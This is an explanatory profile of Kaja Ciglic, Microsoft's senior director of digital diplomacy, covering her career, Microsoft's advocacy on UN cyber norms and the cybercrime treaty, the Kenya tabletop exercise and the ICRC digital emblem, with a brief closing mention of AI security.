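# Kaja Ciglic, Microsoft's senior director of digital diplomacy

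## Who is Kaja Ciglic, and how did she come to lead Microsoft's cyber diplomacy?

Kaja Ciglic is senior director of digital diplomacy at Microsoft and heads the company's Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy (CPD) team, which tries to persuade governments and the United Nations of its views on how states and companies should behave online. After earning two degrees at the London School of Economics, she worked in public affairs, first in Brussels and then in Seattle, for APCO Worldwide, a consultancy that lobbies and runs communications campaigns for companies. She was at Microsoft by January 2017 and a senior director there by October 2019.

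Ciglic and her colleague Nemanja Malisevic explained the work in Microsoft's *Cyberspace and the future of global diplomacy*, an undated joint interview. Ciglic said that, at a basic level, it is about keeping the online environment as stable as possible and letting as many people as possible use it securely. Malisevic said the team talks to governments, mostly foreign ministries and diplomats, individually or in groups, about what responsible behaviour online looks like for a state and for a company. Microsoft calls this digital diplomacy, which means the same thing as cyber diplomacy. Microsoft's job advertisement for a new team member, *Senior Strategist, Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy*, listed the post under government affairs, the usual corporate name for lobbying.

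### Cyber norms and the UN groups that discuss them

Much of the team's work concerns cyber norms. In *Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, a guide for officials drafting national policy, Ciglic defined these as agreed expectations for how states behave in cyberspace, and compared norms in general to people's shared habits about seat belts and crossing the street. Norms are not hard law, and states mostly accept them voluntarily or as a political commitment. Ciglic argues that they matter because they can grow into customary international law, which binds states through their own settled practice, and states can later write them into a treaty.

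One example is the norm of due diligence, under which a state should not let people use its territory to attack other countries' networks. Ciglic raised it at a UN session on 10 July 2025, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C5* (2025). She said that some states break the norm by tolerating criminals who attack other countries from their soil, and that their own security services sometimes join in.

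That complaint raises doubts about rules nobody can enforce. Moliehi Makumane, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gave a partial answer on the same panel. She said states have been copying the norms into their national cybersecurity strategies, which gives others something to hold them to. UNIDIR also hosts a survey in which states grade their own readiness, including whether they have settled on their own reading of the norm on supply chain integrity and whether they have someone for other countries to call when an attack crosses a border. This soft pressure works best on governments that already want to comply.

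States have argued over these norms at the UN in two kinds of group. Six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), the first of which met in 2004, brought together experts from a small number of countries. Malisevic says their significant achievement was agreeing, more than a decade ago, that international law applies in cyberspace. The groups did not settle how it applies. Ciglic pointed out in her guide that international law forbids a state to use force except in self-defence against an armed attack, but governments had not worked out what that rule means when the weapon is software. The talks stalled in 2017.

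The following year the UN set up the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any member state could join. The first group met from 2019 to 2021, and a second, chaired by Singapore, had a five-year mandate that ended in July 2025. Every participating state had to accept a report before the group could adopt it, so the results were modest. Melanie Regimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, listed the main ones in the session that Digital Watch transcribed. States agreed in 2022 to build a directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for use in cyber incidents. It opened in May 2024, and more than 120 states had joined by July 2025. They also agreed on eight confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information on how to protect critical infrastructure. When Regimbal spoke, delegates in New York were on the second-to-last day of negotiating a final report meant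 to establish a permanent forum for the talks.

### Why a company takes part, and what it cannot do

Malisevic openly gave a commercial reason for Microsoft's interest. He said the company needs the trust of its many users, including many governments, and that if people trust cyberspace they will use it, which helps Microsoft and its competitors sell things. Ciglic said that because so many people use Microsoft's technology, the company sees more of what happens online than almost anyone, and has a responsibility to use what it learns to keep the online world safe.

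A more direct interest shows in the rules Microsoft has proposed. Brad Smith, its president, called in February 2017 for a Digital Geneva Convention. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, and the new treaty would protect people online in times of peace. Ciglic's guide sets out six commitments for governments:

- not to target technology companies, the private sector or critical infrastructure;
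- to help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks;
- to report software flaws to the vendor instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them;
- to show restraint in developing cyberweapons, and to keep any they do develop limited, precise and not reusable;
- to work against the spread of such weapons;
- to limit offensive operations so as to avoid a mass event.

Most computer users would gain from all six. But the first three would also help any large software maker, and a diplomat negotiating with one would be right to notice that.

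The UN talks stalled the same year Smith made his proposal, and Microsoft put its effort into agreements that did not depend on them. In 2018 it became a founding signatory of the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies that promise to protect their users and oppose attacks on innocent civilians. The alliance now has more than 160 members, according to the Microsoft team's web page, *Cybersecurity Policy and Diplomacy*. Later that year Microsoft helped launch the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a statement of principles that, like the Accord, is not a treaty and does not bind states. Malisevic describes it as the first such set of principles that governments, industry and civil society agreed on together.

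A company has very little power in formal negotiations because only states can propose a treaty or ask for a change to a draft. Malisevic said the team instead explains to friendly governments why a position serves a common interest and encourages them to argue for it themselves. That takes years, and Microsoft has to depend on how much a given ministry cares.

Microsoft asks for multistakeholder diplomacy, meaning talks in which companies, civil society and academics get a hearing before governments decide. Smith calls this "a voice, not a vote". Ciglic used the same words in July 2025, then made clear that Microsoft often does not get even a voice in the UN talks on norms. She said it applies to take part each time, and countries block it "every single time". Normally one country objects, sometimes two, and most recently she thought it had been three, though she did not name them.

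The exclusion comes from that forum's own rules. Ciglic told the same audience that the three-year negotiations over the UN cybercrime convention, a separate treaty, had "really good modalities", the diplomats' word for the terms on which outsiders may attend and speak. She hoped that whatever succeeded the OEWG would adopt them.

### From APCO to Microsoft

Almost everything public about Ciglic's career comes from speaker biographies, and most of these are copies of one text, presumably supplied by Ciglic or her employer. The fullest version is GFCE's *Kaja Ciglic*, on the website of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kaja Ciglic* repeats it nearly word for word, and EU Cyber Direct's *Kaja Ciglic* is a shorter version. The only contradiction concerns one detail about her second degree.

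Ciglic earned a BSc in international relations and history and then a degree in European politics, both from the London School of Economics. The second degree is an MSc in the shared text but an MA in ITU's *Kaja Ciglic*, an older biography on the website of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies.

Ciglic was a director at APCO's Brussels office, where she ran pan-European campaigns for clients with regulatory and antitrust problems. She then moved to Seattle to lead the firm's technology practice, directing public affairs and communications for technology companies. The London Conference's *Kaja Ciglic*, which spells her surname Ciglič, focuses on this side of her career, including lobbying, corporate communications, negotiation and her clients in technology and finance, and does not mention cybersecurity. No source gives dates for either APCO post.

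Ciglic may have first known Microsoft as a client, but no document places her on APCO's Microsoft account, and her dates in Brussels are unknown. Microsoft was one of APCO's key clients by June 2010, according to APCO Worldwide's *Nicoletti Takes Helm of APCO's Brussels Office* (2010), and Garry Walsh, whom APCO put in charge of the account worldwide, had run the Brussels office until then. The location of Microsoft's headquarters, just outside Seattle, is also consistent with this possibility.

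The date she changed employers is also uncertain, but the range is fairly narrow. Her first dated appearance for Microsoft is in the programme for ITU's *Cybersecurity and Risk Assessments in Practice* (2017), a workshop on 26 January 2017 where she and a speaker from Huawei covered supply chain risks. The undated ITU biography, which is in the same web folder and probably belongs to the same event, lists her as a senior cybersecurity strategist on Microsoft's Government Security Policy and Strategy team.

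The team's name helps a little in dating Ciglic's biography. Angela McKay, a Microsoft director who later contributed to Ciglic's guide, worked in 2014 for a team called Global Security Strategy and Diplomacy, according to her biography for Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference. By 2016, Microsoft slides listed her as director of Government Security Policy and Strategy. If the group changed its name between those dates, Ciglic's biography was written after the change, most likely in 2016 or the first weeks of 2017. She could have joined some time before then.

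The ITU text describes Ciglic as "driving strategic change, both within Microsoft and externally", and as working on critical infrastructure protection, risk management, information sharing and incident response. McKay's 2014 biography uses the same phrases in nearly the same order. They were evidently the team's stock description of itself, so they are good evidence of the group's work but only weak evidence of Ciglic's own part in it.

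She next led Microsoft's international cybersecurity policy work. The guide quoted above is undated but probably comes from this period. It mentions the Tech Accord, so it was written in 2018 or later. Most of it is practical advice for governments on how to write a national strategy, set up a cybersecurity agency, and draft laws on cybercrime and critical infrastructure. It defines norms briefly near the start and discusses them in more detail, along with the Digital Geneva Convention, in a section on international strategy just before the conclusion.

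Ciglic was senior director of digital diplomacy by 3 October 2019, when the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) interviewed her for its *Spotlight* at its annual security conference, which that year was about conflict and technology. She signed posts on Microsoft's policy blog with the same title in August 2021, September 2022 and December 2023.

With the new title, Ciglic's focus shifted from how governments should regulate security at home to how they should treat each other online. Jan Neutze had previously handled part of this work. In June 2018, according to Personal Democracy Forum's *Jan Neutze*, he was Microsoft's director of cybersecurity policy and ran both its work to protect elections from hacking and its campaign for a Digital Geneva Convention. Training slides from the United States Telecommunications Training Institute (USTTI, 2021) show that by early 2021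 Microsoft had divided the field among three strands of a Digital Diplomacy team, Defending Democracy, Digital Peace and Cybersecurity Policy. Neutze was responsible for Defending Democracy. Ciglic's biographies from her time on the team say she led work on "international peace and stability", which appears to match Digital Peace, and the moderator of the July 2025 session introduced her as senior director of digital peace. The norms work therefore seems to have passed from Neutze to Ciglic at some point after mid-2018, although no announcement confirms it.

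The CPD team she now heads appears to combine the second strand with the third. *Digital Diplomacy*, Microsoft's short statement of the team's purpose, describes this as an "integrated approach" and argues that one team should deal with both because governments regulate cyberspace and also fight in it. Ciglic had by then led Microsoft's work on each. That is probably the best available explanation of why she got the job, but it is inferred from job titles, and the date of her appointment is not public.

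### Her place in the company

The CPD team belongs to Customer Security and Trust, a Microsoft organisation that Tom Burt led in 2020 and Amy Hogan-Burney leads now. Above that is Smith, who as vice chair and president speaks for Microsoft on public policy. The reporting lines in between are less clear. In March 2021 Microsoft's blog listed Kate O'Sullivan as general manager of digital diplomacy, a rank that would normally put her above the senior directors. In the job advertisement for a CPD strategist, the post reports to "the Digital Diplomacy lead", who is not named.

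Malisevic is the colleague whose work with Ciglic is easiest to document. He has the same title as she does, and the introduction to their interview calls them both leaders of the CPD team, though it describes Ciglic as its head. He came from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), where he was a cyber security officer, according to The Org's *Nemanja Malisevic*. In the interview, he answered most of the questions about negotiating tactics and the history of the UN talks, while she answered those about spyware companies, humanitarian law and artificial intelligence. That may reflect how they divide their work, or only how the interview was edited.

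The *Cybersecurity Policy Framework* credits Ciglic as sole author and McKay, John Hering and Theo Moore as contributors. Hering, who has also written an article with her, was then at Wimmer Solutions. Moore was at APCO, and had worked in its Brussels office for eight years when APCO Worldwide (2017) announced Moore's promotion to deputy managing director. Ciglic therefore continued to work with APCO after she left it, as an author for its client, Microsoft.

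For the others, the record shows only that they and Ciglic shared an employer. Neutze joined Microsoft in 2011 after three years at UN headquarters. From 2013 to 2017, according to Aspen Institute Kyiv's *Jan Neutze*, he built up its cybersecurity policy team in Brussels. He later held the same senior director title as Ciglic. He and Ciglic must have dealt with each other often, but the record includes no joint publication or appearance. In March 2021 O'Sullivan wrote about the UN cybersecurity talks on Microsoft's blog, and Ciglic did so that August, each under her own name. Hogan-Burney and Smith are Ciglic's superiors, and the evidence of a tie to Smith is that she argues for his ideas.

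Outside Microsoft, Ciglic sits on the Strategic Steering Committee of the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), a network of governments, companies and non-profit groups that coordinate help for countries still building up their cyber defences. The GFCE lists her as a member but gives no start date.

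## What has she argued about rules for states and companies online?

Ciglic has said fairly little under her own name: two pieces written with John Hering, some posts on Microsoft's blog, and a number of interviews and panel remarks. Microsoft has published much more on the same subjects without naming an author, including the detailed arguments about the cybercrime treaty.

### Letting outsiders into the UN talks

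Her longest-running argument is that governments cannot make workable rules for the internet if they exclude everyone else from the discussion. *The future of cyberspace* (Ciglic and Hering, 2020) begins with a short history of attacks. In 2007 hackers knocked Estonian banks and government services offline after the government said it would move a Soviet war memorial. In 2010 the Stuxnet worm ruined nearly a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Those attacks had particular targets, but in 2017 the WannaCry ransomware reached more than 150 countries within hours. A month later NotPetya spread from Ukraine and did damage that the White House put at more than $10 billion. By 2020 criminals and states were attacking hospitals during a pandemic.

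They argued that diplomacy has not kept up, partly because attackers are hard to identify and even harder to tie to a government. They favored admitting companies mainly because private firms led the building of the digital world and still do. They also cited attribution, since Microsoft's own staff had traced attacks on healthcare to criminals and to several states.

A year later, Ciglic applied this to the final report of the last GGE, a UN document. She welcomed it in her Microsoft post of 30 August 2021, *The next chapter of cyber diplomacy at the United Nations beckons*. In the report, experts from 25 states explained for the first time how to carry out the 11 norms agreed in 2015. They also listed sectors that states should not attack, including healthcare, power, water, finance and elections. But they again left open how international law applies online, and they barely mentioned anyone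 outside government. Ciglic wanted a permanent UN body to replace working groups that expire, with minimum standards for consulting companies and civil society in writing and in person. France, Egypt and other countries had already proposed a standing "Programme of Action", and she did not want to wait five years for it.

Ciglic and Hering (2021), in *A multi-stakeholder foundation for peace in cyberspace*, made the case for a multi-stakeholder approach to an academic readership. They contrasted what "multi-stakeholder" meant in early plans for internet governance with the UN's groups since 2004, which were temporary and mostly open to only a few states, while conflict between states online kept growing. They then described five initiatives that began outside the UN from 2018 onwards: the Charter of Trust, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, the Paris Call, the Contract for the Web and the Let's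 Talk Cyber dialogues. The paper is a participant's account, since Microsoft helped start the Tech Accord and the Paris Call, and Ciglic moderated a November 2021 session advertised in LetsTalkCyber's *Responsible state behaviour at the UN*.

According to *Editorial introduction vol 6.3*, in the same issue of the journal, the main achievement of the first OEWG was that every UN member adopted norms which other groups, such as the GGE, had already agreed. This is awkward for the article because the closed format that Ciglic and Hering criticised had produced most of the content.

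Ciglic got the permanent body she wanted, but not much of the access. The second OEWG ended in July 2025 with a consensus to set up a Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. Under the rules published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, most outside organisations can attend the formal sessions only if no state objects, and an objecting state does not have to give a reason. After an objection, the chair has up to three months to consult informally, and the organisation is let in only if states reach consensus. Accreditation lasts for the rest of a five-year cycle and includes a right to speak in a slot set aside for outsiders.

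In the first year states used the rule heavily. In *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026) counted 92 applicants, of which states blocked 50, including Hakmeh and Kaspar's own organisations. Russia alone objected to 43. When the chair opened the outsiders' meeting in July, 14 organisations had asked for the floor and each had four minutes, a total of less than an hour in a five-day session (United Nations, 2026). Microsoft and the Tech Accord both signed Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026), which protested against the blocking, but this does not show that they had been blocked themselves. Outsiders can still join the mechanism's informal thematic groups, whose meetings UNODA has scheduled for 7–11 December 2026.

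Many governments would not see any of this as a fault. Even HCSS's *Cyberstability Paper Series* (2021), which favours a larger role for outsiders, concedes that peace and security are "first of all a governmental affair". Shires (2020), in *Ambiguity and Appropriation*, points out that non-Western states gain relative power in a states-only forum, whereas multistakeholder talks bring in mainly Western companies and civil society groups. To a diplomat who thinks this way, a seat for Microsoft looks like a second seat for the United States. Hakmeh and Kaspar reasonably reply that rich governments can consult their own companies at home, so poorer ones lose most when experts are kept away from the UN. That may persuade the poorer states, but it gives Russia no reason to stop objecting.

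### "Information security" and the cybercrime convention

In her joint interview with Malisevic, Ciglic attributed much of the disagreement to differences in vocabulary. Western governments use "cybersecurity" to mean protecting the infrastructure that runs the internet. Russia talks about "information security", and both Russia and China include the data and content that travel over that infrastructure. A rule that protects an "information space" can therefore cover what people write, which turns a negotiation about hacking into one about free speech.

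In June 2021 Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations called the General Assembly the key platform for "IIS-related issues", meaning international information security. Shires quotes Egypt's 2014 constitution, which makes the security of "information space" part of the country's system of economy and security. But Shires warns against sorting countries into two camps, because Egypt and the Gulf states regulate speech much as Russia does while working closely with American and European security companies.

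The dispute mattered most in the talks on the UN cybercrime convention. Russia first proposed the convention in 2017 as an alternative to the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty (Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum, 2026, *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention*). Ciglic discussed the draft in 2023 with two hosts from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, in the Distilling Cyber Policy episode *UN Cybercrime Convention with Kaja Ciglic*. The published notes list topics including the treaty's origins and scope and the role of industry, but don't give her arguments. The best guide to her view of such treaties is probably her remark in the joint interview that countries with urgent security problems may agree to anything that looks as if it could help, even if it later damages freedom of speech, and that some states know how to exploit this.

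The specific objections to the draft UN cybercrime treaty come from Microsoft. In August 2023 it became the first large technology company to oppose the draft, according to The Record's *Microsoft joins opposition to current version of UN cybercrime treaty*. Amy Hogan-Burney wrote at the time that the treaty should not give authoritarian states a way to criminalise online content, Axios' *Microsoft's pitch for the UN cybercrime treaty* reported. Microsoft's *Cybercrime Convention Negotiations*, an unsigned paper for the final negotiating session in 2024, sets out the objections most fully.

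Microsoft's main concern was the treaty's scope. The draft defined offences in Articles 7 to 17, but it also let states use the treaty's powers to gather and exchange electronic evidence for other serious crimes, which it did not define. A government that treats criticism as a serious crime could then ask other countries for data about its critics. Microsoft wanted to limit every power in the treaty to the listed offences. In line with Ciglic's point about vocabulary, it also asked states to delete all references to "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes" and keep the word "cybercrime".

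Among many other demands, Microsoft asked states to delete two articles on real-time surveillance and to require advance notice to a country whenever another state requests data stored there. Other changes would have protected people who work on computer systems. Security researchers find flaws by probing other people's systems, sometimes without permission, and the draft made any unauthorised access a crime. Microsoft asked that the offence require criminal intent. It also wanted to delete Article 28(4), which would let a state compel anyone who knows how a computer system works to help search it. An engineer on a business trip might have to hand over passwords in secret. Microsoft had its own reasons to object because it employs many engineers, but the danger it described would also apply to a hospital's IT staff.

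Microsoft concluded that "no outcome is better than a bad outcome" and urged states to join the Budapest Convention, which had 75 parties. However, Shires found that Egypt and the Gulf states had borrowed from that convention when they wrote cybercrime laws to use against political opponents, so narrower Western drafting does not prevent abuse. Russia has also never joined it. Glen Prichard, who heads the cybercrime section of the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, told the July 2025 session transcribed by Digital Watch that 155 states had taken part in negotiating the new treaty and that it aims to leave cybercriminals no safe havens. Russia helped to write the new treaty, so it has at least some chance of binding Russia, though the safe havens Ciglic complains about seem to exist because governments want them.

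The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, but Microsoft did not get the scope it wanted. Pielemeier and colleagues write that the text leaves "cybercrime" undefined, makes it hard for a state to refuse cooperation, and allows for a later protocol that could add offences. They work for the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that Microsoft helped found, but rights groups with no such link made similar complaints. More than 70 states signed at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not, and by March 2026 had given no sign that it would.

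Implementation has begun slowly. In January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on rules for the conference that will oversee the treaty, and they postponed the matter for a year. Under the current draft, outsiders would have to reapply for every session and could not refer to the situation in any particular country. The conference may not follow the access rules used in the treaty negotiations, which Ciglic held up in July 2025 as a model for the rest of the UN.

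### Companies that sell break-in tools

Ciglic uses the term "cyber mercenaries" for private companies that develop and sell tools for breaking into devices and accounts. Their best-known product is spyware, which buyers often use against journalists and dissidents. She told Microsoft's interviewer that this is "not a future problem", and surveillance is only part of her reason. Spyware usually gets onto a phone through a flaw in the phone's software. Other machines running that software have the same flaw, so an attacker who knows about it may also be able to use it against a water or power company. The seller has a strong incentive to keep the flaw secret, because it loses most of its value once the manufacturer repairs it.

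In GZERO Media's *Why snooping in your private life is big business*, part of a video series produced in partnership with Microsoft, Ciglic called the growing market for snooping tools, whose customers include governments, "a very strong concern" for the company. Discussing attacks on the International Committee of the Red Cross and the International Court of Justice in the same series, she objected to unscrupulous governments spending taxpayers' money on tools that disrupt such organisations.

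Ciglic wants technology companies to keep to pledges like the Tech Accord's, and governments to agree on regulation through the Pall Mall Process. Britain and France launched that process in 2024 to set limits on the trade in commercial hacking tools, and in 2025 a group of states endorsed a code of practice under it. The code is voluntary, a weakness it shares with the UN norms.

It is harder to decide which sales are wrong, because police forces also buy these tools and say they need them to investigate serious crime. Ciglic defines what mercenaries sell as "irresponsible or illegal uses of technology", which assumes an answer to the question regulators would have to settle. *Cyber Mercenaries Decoded* (Rice, 2024) uses the more neutral phrase "cyber intrusion capabilities" in its subtitle. Microsoft has a clear interest here too, since some of these companies make money by breaking its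 products. It has also supported research on the subject, including *Cyber Mercenaries* (Timur, 2023), a report for an Indian think tank on why responses to the trade have failed.

### Answering attacks by states

In 2021 Ciglic wrote that states must face consequences when they break the rules, but she did not say what the consequences should be. She was more specific in an April 2026 interview with Help Net Security, *AI is speeding up nation-state cyber programs*. Governments tend to respond to a big intrusion with sanctions and indictments. She considers both useful, but would add economic or diplomatic pressure that governments can raise or lower as the attacker's behaviour changes. For example, the pressure could stay in place until the intruders "verifiably exit compromised networks".

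Suppose one state's hackers are inside another country's telephone network. The victim names the state and, with its allies, restricts trade with some of that state's technology companies. It also announces that the restriction will end if the hackers leave and stay out. Telephone operators and security companies then watch for the hackers' known tools and connections. If they see nothing for six months, the allies lift part of the restriction. If the hackers return, the allies restore it. An indictment gives the attacker no such reason to leave, because prosecutors do not normally drop charges when a hacker leaves a network.

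The "verifiably" condition would be hard to meet. Investigators can confirm that the hackers have stopped using the entrances they know about, but they can't prove that there are no others. Most governments also deny such operations, and a state that says it was never in the network can't easily announce that it has left. Ciglic and Hering themselves stressed in 2020 how hard it is to link an attacker to a government. Ciglic does not say who would do the checking. The staff of large software companies, including Microsoft, would often be best placed to do it. If they did, a private company would have a say in when sanctions end.

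Ciglic suggests that the United States respond to ransomware by designating "state sponsors of cybercrime", as it already does for terrorism. This would put pressure on governments that shelter gangs and could arrest their members, giving some force to the due diligence norm. But it might have little effect on countries already under heavy sanctions, which probably include the most likely candidates. It is hard to see how another label would hurt North Korea, whose hacking Ciglic describes as a "state-directed criminal enterprise" that raises money for the government through cryptocurrency theft and fraudulent IT jobs.

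She was more cautious about NATO. Under Article 5 of its treaty, the allies treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, but they have never said exactly when a cyberattack would count. Ciglic thinks some vagueness helps deter attackers but becomes a liability without "credible thresholds and response pathways". The standard argument for staying vague is that attackers could learn from a published threshold how much they can get away with. Ciglic doesn't propose a number or a test, but she wants long campaigns to bring a reliable response even when they fall well short of war, which would remove much of the advantage of staying just below the threshold.

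Asked for one change to how democracies coordinate, she chose permanent working links between governments and "trusted private-sector operators", set up before a crisis. At present too much depends on who happens to know whom. She named trust as the biggest obstacle, because governments hesitate to share sensitive information across borders and with companies. They have some reason to hesitate, since the trusted operators would learn early about threats and government weaknesses, and several of them sell security products to the same governments.

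### A company proposing rules for governments

Scholars raised this kind of worry about Microsoft before Ciglic published any of these proposals. In *Unpacking Cyber Norms*, a 2018 article, Hurel and Lobato treat the company as a "norm entrepreneur", the political scientists' term for someone who tries to persuade others to adopt a new standard of behaviour. Companies that do this usually begin by adopting their own code of conduct, which competitors may copy, but Microsoft set out to change the behaviour of states. Hurel and Lobato argue that governments accept a big software company's authority on technical questions, but that this does not make the company, which voters did not choose and cannot remove, a legitimate author of international rules.

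Microsoft also sells to the governments it is trying to persuade. Hurel and Lobato describe its Government Security Program, which began in 2003 and eventually offered governments controlled access to source code and information about threats. They suggest it was an early attempt to become a leading supplier of security services to governments and to bodies such as NATO. They also report that sceptics of the Digital Geneva Convention complain that some of the weaknesses attackers exploit come from insecure software. A treaty that restrained only states would place no obligations on software makers.

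After Microsoft published proposed norms in 2015, some officials asked why it was concerned only with states, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Microsoft has since proposed norms for companies too, and the Tech Accord commits its members to some. *Big Tech Hits the Diplomatic Circuit* (Gorwa and Peez, 2020) uses the Accord as its case, and its subtitle includes both "norm entrepreneurship" and "policy advocacy," which are hard to tell apart.

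Ciglic replies that companies should have a voice and not a vote, a position she shares with Brad Smith, which means that companies advise and states decide. An essay published by Normative Orders goes further, arguing that technology companies may have an obligation to help set norms because they have the expertise and the internet remains largely unregulated. At the UN, the facts mostly support Ciglic. The Global Mechanism's rules reserve all negotiation and decisions for states. EU Cyber Direct's *Cyber diplomacy in 2021* found that consultation had not put any company or civil society group in charge, and Microsoft lost the argument over the scope of the cybercrime treaty.

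The reply is less convincing outside the UN. Microsoft also makes its case to friendly ministries in private, and it has helped produce outside work that agrees with it, such as a 2019 German Marshall Fund paper that favours multistakeholder talks and acknowledges the partnership with Microsoft. Governments can ignore all of this, but there is no public record of what Microsoft asks for in foreign ministries comparable to the article-by-article record of its requests in the cybercrime negotiations.

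## What does she work on now, and where does AI come in?

In April 2026 Help Net Security introduced Ciglic as senior director for cybersecurity policy and diplomacy, but on 4 May Microsoft published a post under her name with her older title, senior director of digital diplomacy. Her joint interview with Malisevic uses the older title and also calls her the head of the CPD team, so one title is probably her rank and the other describes the team she runs. Microsoft has announced no change since May 2026, so she probably still holds the post. Her team reports to Amy Hogan-Burney's Customer Security and Trust organisation.

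### The team's programme

Much of the team's work is ordinary lobbying over regulation. Microsoft's *Shaping Global Policy for a Secure Future*, a paper evidently written in 2025, complains that governments define incidents differently and set different thresholds for reporting them, so security staff at companies that work in many countries spend time on paperwork. In April 2025 Microsoft joined more than 50 chief information security officers in asking governments to align their rules. It also belongs to a group that advises the European Commission on the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law that sets minimum security requirements for digital products sold in the EU. Microsoft also asks governments to switch early to encryption that a quantum computer could not break, because spies can copy encrypted data today and wait for a machine that can read it.

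The rest is closer to diplomacy, and some of it is paying for or hosting other people's work. Microsoft has held roundtables with American University on what separates ordinary spying from destabilising cyberespionage. It supports research on deterrence at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, which fits Ciglic's interest in making states face consequences for attacks. It was a founding donor of the CyberPeace Institute, which helps charities defend their networks, and nearly 100 Microsoft employees volunteer there. Ciglic presumably oversees most of this, but her role in each project is not public. The project on which she is named is in Kenya.

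### The Nairobi exercise

Microsoft announced its Advancing Regional Cybersecurity (ARC) initiative in May 2025, at a conference in Geneva on helping countries build up their cyber defences. Hogan-Burney signed the announcement. The first partner was Kenya's National Computer and Cybercrime Coordination Committee (NC4), with which Microsoft planned a roundtable to identify Kenya's priorities, then a tabletop exercise, and then a toolkit that other countries could adapt. NC4 had already joined the Government Security Program, the scheme in which Hurel and Lobato see a commercial motive. Microsoft was therefore advising a body it already worked with, though that doesn't make the exercise a sales pitch.

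The exercise took place in Nairobi in December 2025. According to Ciglic's Microsoft post, *Strengthening cyber capacity in Kenya* (2026), the participants came from government, regulators, the police, universities, private companies and operators of critical infrastructure. They worked through scenarios that included AI-enabled breaches, ransomware and disruption of infrastructure. Ciglic wrote that the first decisions in a major incident "aren't technical—they're human", and that the aim was to test how people make decisions under pressure.

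Her post doesn't describe the scenarios in any detail, but an exercise like this can reveal gaps in planning without the damage of a real attack. Kenya, for example, relies heavily on mobile payments. If ransomware stopped a large payments company, its engineers would know how to start restoring the system, but not whether to call the financial regulator or the police first, who should tell the public, or whether banks should disconnect from the company in the meantime. Two agencies might each believe they were in charge and give contradictory orders.

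Participants found that they needed clearer expectations about who leads and with what authority, trusted channels for sharing information, and an agreed way of responding. These needs are not peculiar to Kenya. A month earlier, Ciglic had complained of much the same problem, that cooperation among democracies depends too much on informal relationships. The lessons could therefore plausibly transfer to other countries, as Microsoft hopes, but an experienced official could probably have listed the same needs beforehand. The exercise may have been more useful for getting participants to agree on these needs than for identifying them.

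The toolkit, which Microsoft produced with NC4 and another partner, RiskSight, turns the gaps into a 12-month roadmap. It recommends that Kenya:

- settle who leads nationally in a major incident;
- write standard response plans that teams can rehearse;
- set clearer thresholds for passing an incident upwards, and connect the security operations centres, the teams that watch networks for intruders;
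- agree common rules for handling sensitive information, make it safer to report problems in good faith, and repeat the joint exercises.

In the post, Ciglic does not say which of these Kenya's government has accepted or who would pay for them. Ciglic also writes that Microsoft has begun similar work in Mexico, but does not name a partner there.

All of this comes from Microsoft. Kenyan media covered the launch, but HapaKenya's *Microsoft & NC4 partner to create robust cybersecurity defenses in Kenya* (2025) repeated the company's announcement, and TechArena (2025) ran the story in "Brand Spot", a section where companies supply their own material. There appears to be no independent report of the December exercise. If the roadmap's 12 months began when Microsoft published it, they end in May 2027. It would be fairly easy to check then whether Kenya has settled who leads in a major incident,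 and the answer would be better evidence about ARC than anything published so far.

### A red cross for computer networks

Pilots can recognize a hospital protected by the laws of war by the red cross on its roof. A hospital's servers have no similar marker and often look from the outside like any other machine on the internet, so the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a digital emblem that software can read. Ciglic said in the joint interview that hospitals and aid operations increasingly depend on data and networks, and that Microsoft is working with the ICRC to strengthen their legal protection.

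In outline, the scheme would require an organisation to prove that it is entitled to protection. The organisation would then attach the emblem to its web domains, internet address ranges, or particular programs and data it runs in the cloud. Anyone who came across those systems could read the emblem, so an attacker's software could check for it and leave them alone, and a cloud provider could see which customers to protect first. This only works if everybody uses the same emblem, so its backers are taking it through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

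*Shaping Global Policy* says the ICRC leads the project and Microsoft contributes to the standards, reference implementations (working examples that other developers can copy) and efforts to put the emblem into practice. On its web page, the CPD team claims a larger role for Microsoft, saying it is "spearheading standardization efforts". The more modest account is probably safer, since it also comes from Microsoft and gives more detail.

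An emblem can't block an attack, but it should help most with armed forces that want to obey the law, or at least avoid being caught breaking it, because they could no longer claim to have mistaken a hospital for a military network. Ransomware gangs don't have that worry, and might even use the emblem to find hospitals desperate enough to pay. Microsoft points to built-in safeguards, including checks on who may use the emblem. Those checks could stop an arms manufacturer from displaying it, but they wouldn't stop a criminal from reading it. The painted red cross has been worth having even though attackers have always been able to see it too.

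### AI in the team's work

Microsoft divides AI security into three parts. The first is stopping attackers from using AI. Microsoft and OpenAI look for hackers who use their models and cut them off, and Microsoft has promised to warn other AI providers when it sees hackers on their systems. The second is helping defenders use AI, for example to find flaws and decide which to repair first. The third is protecting AI systems themselves from attacks such as data poisoning, where someone corrupts the data a model learns from, and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

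In June 2024, before the Nairobi exercise, Microsoft and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, held what Microsoft calls the first tabletop exercise on AI security, with more than 50 people from industry and several governments. The team's page also lists the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with severe risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks.

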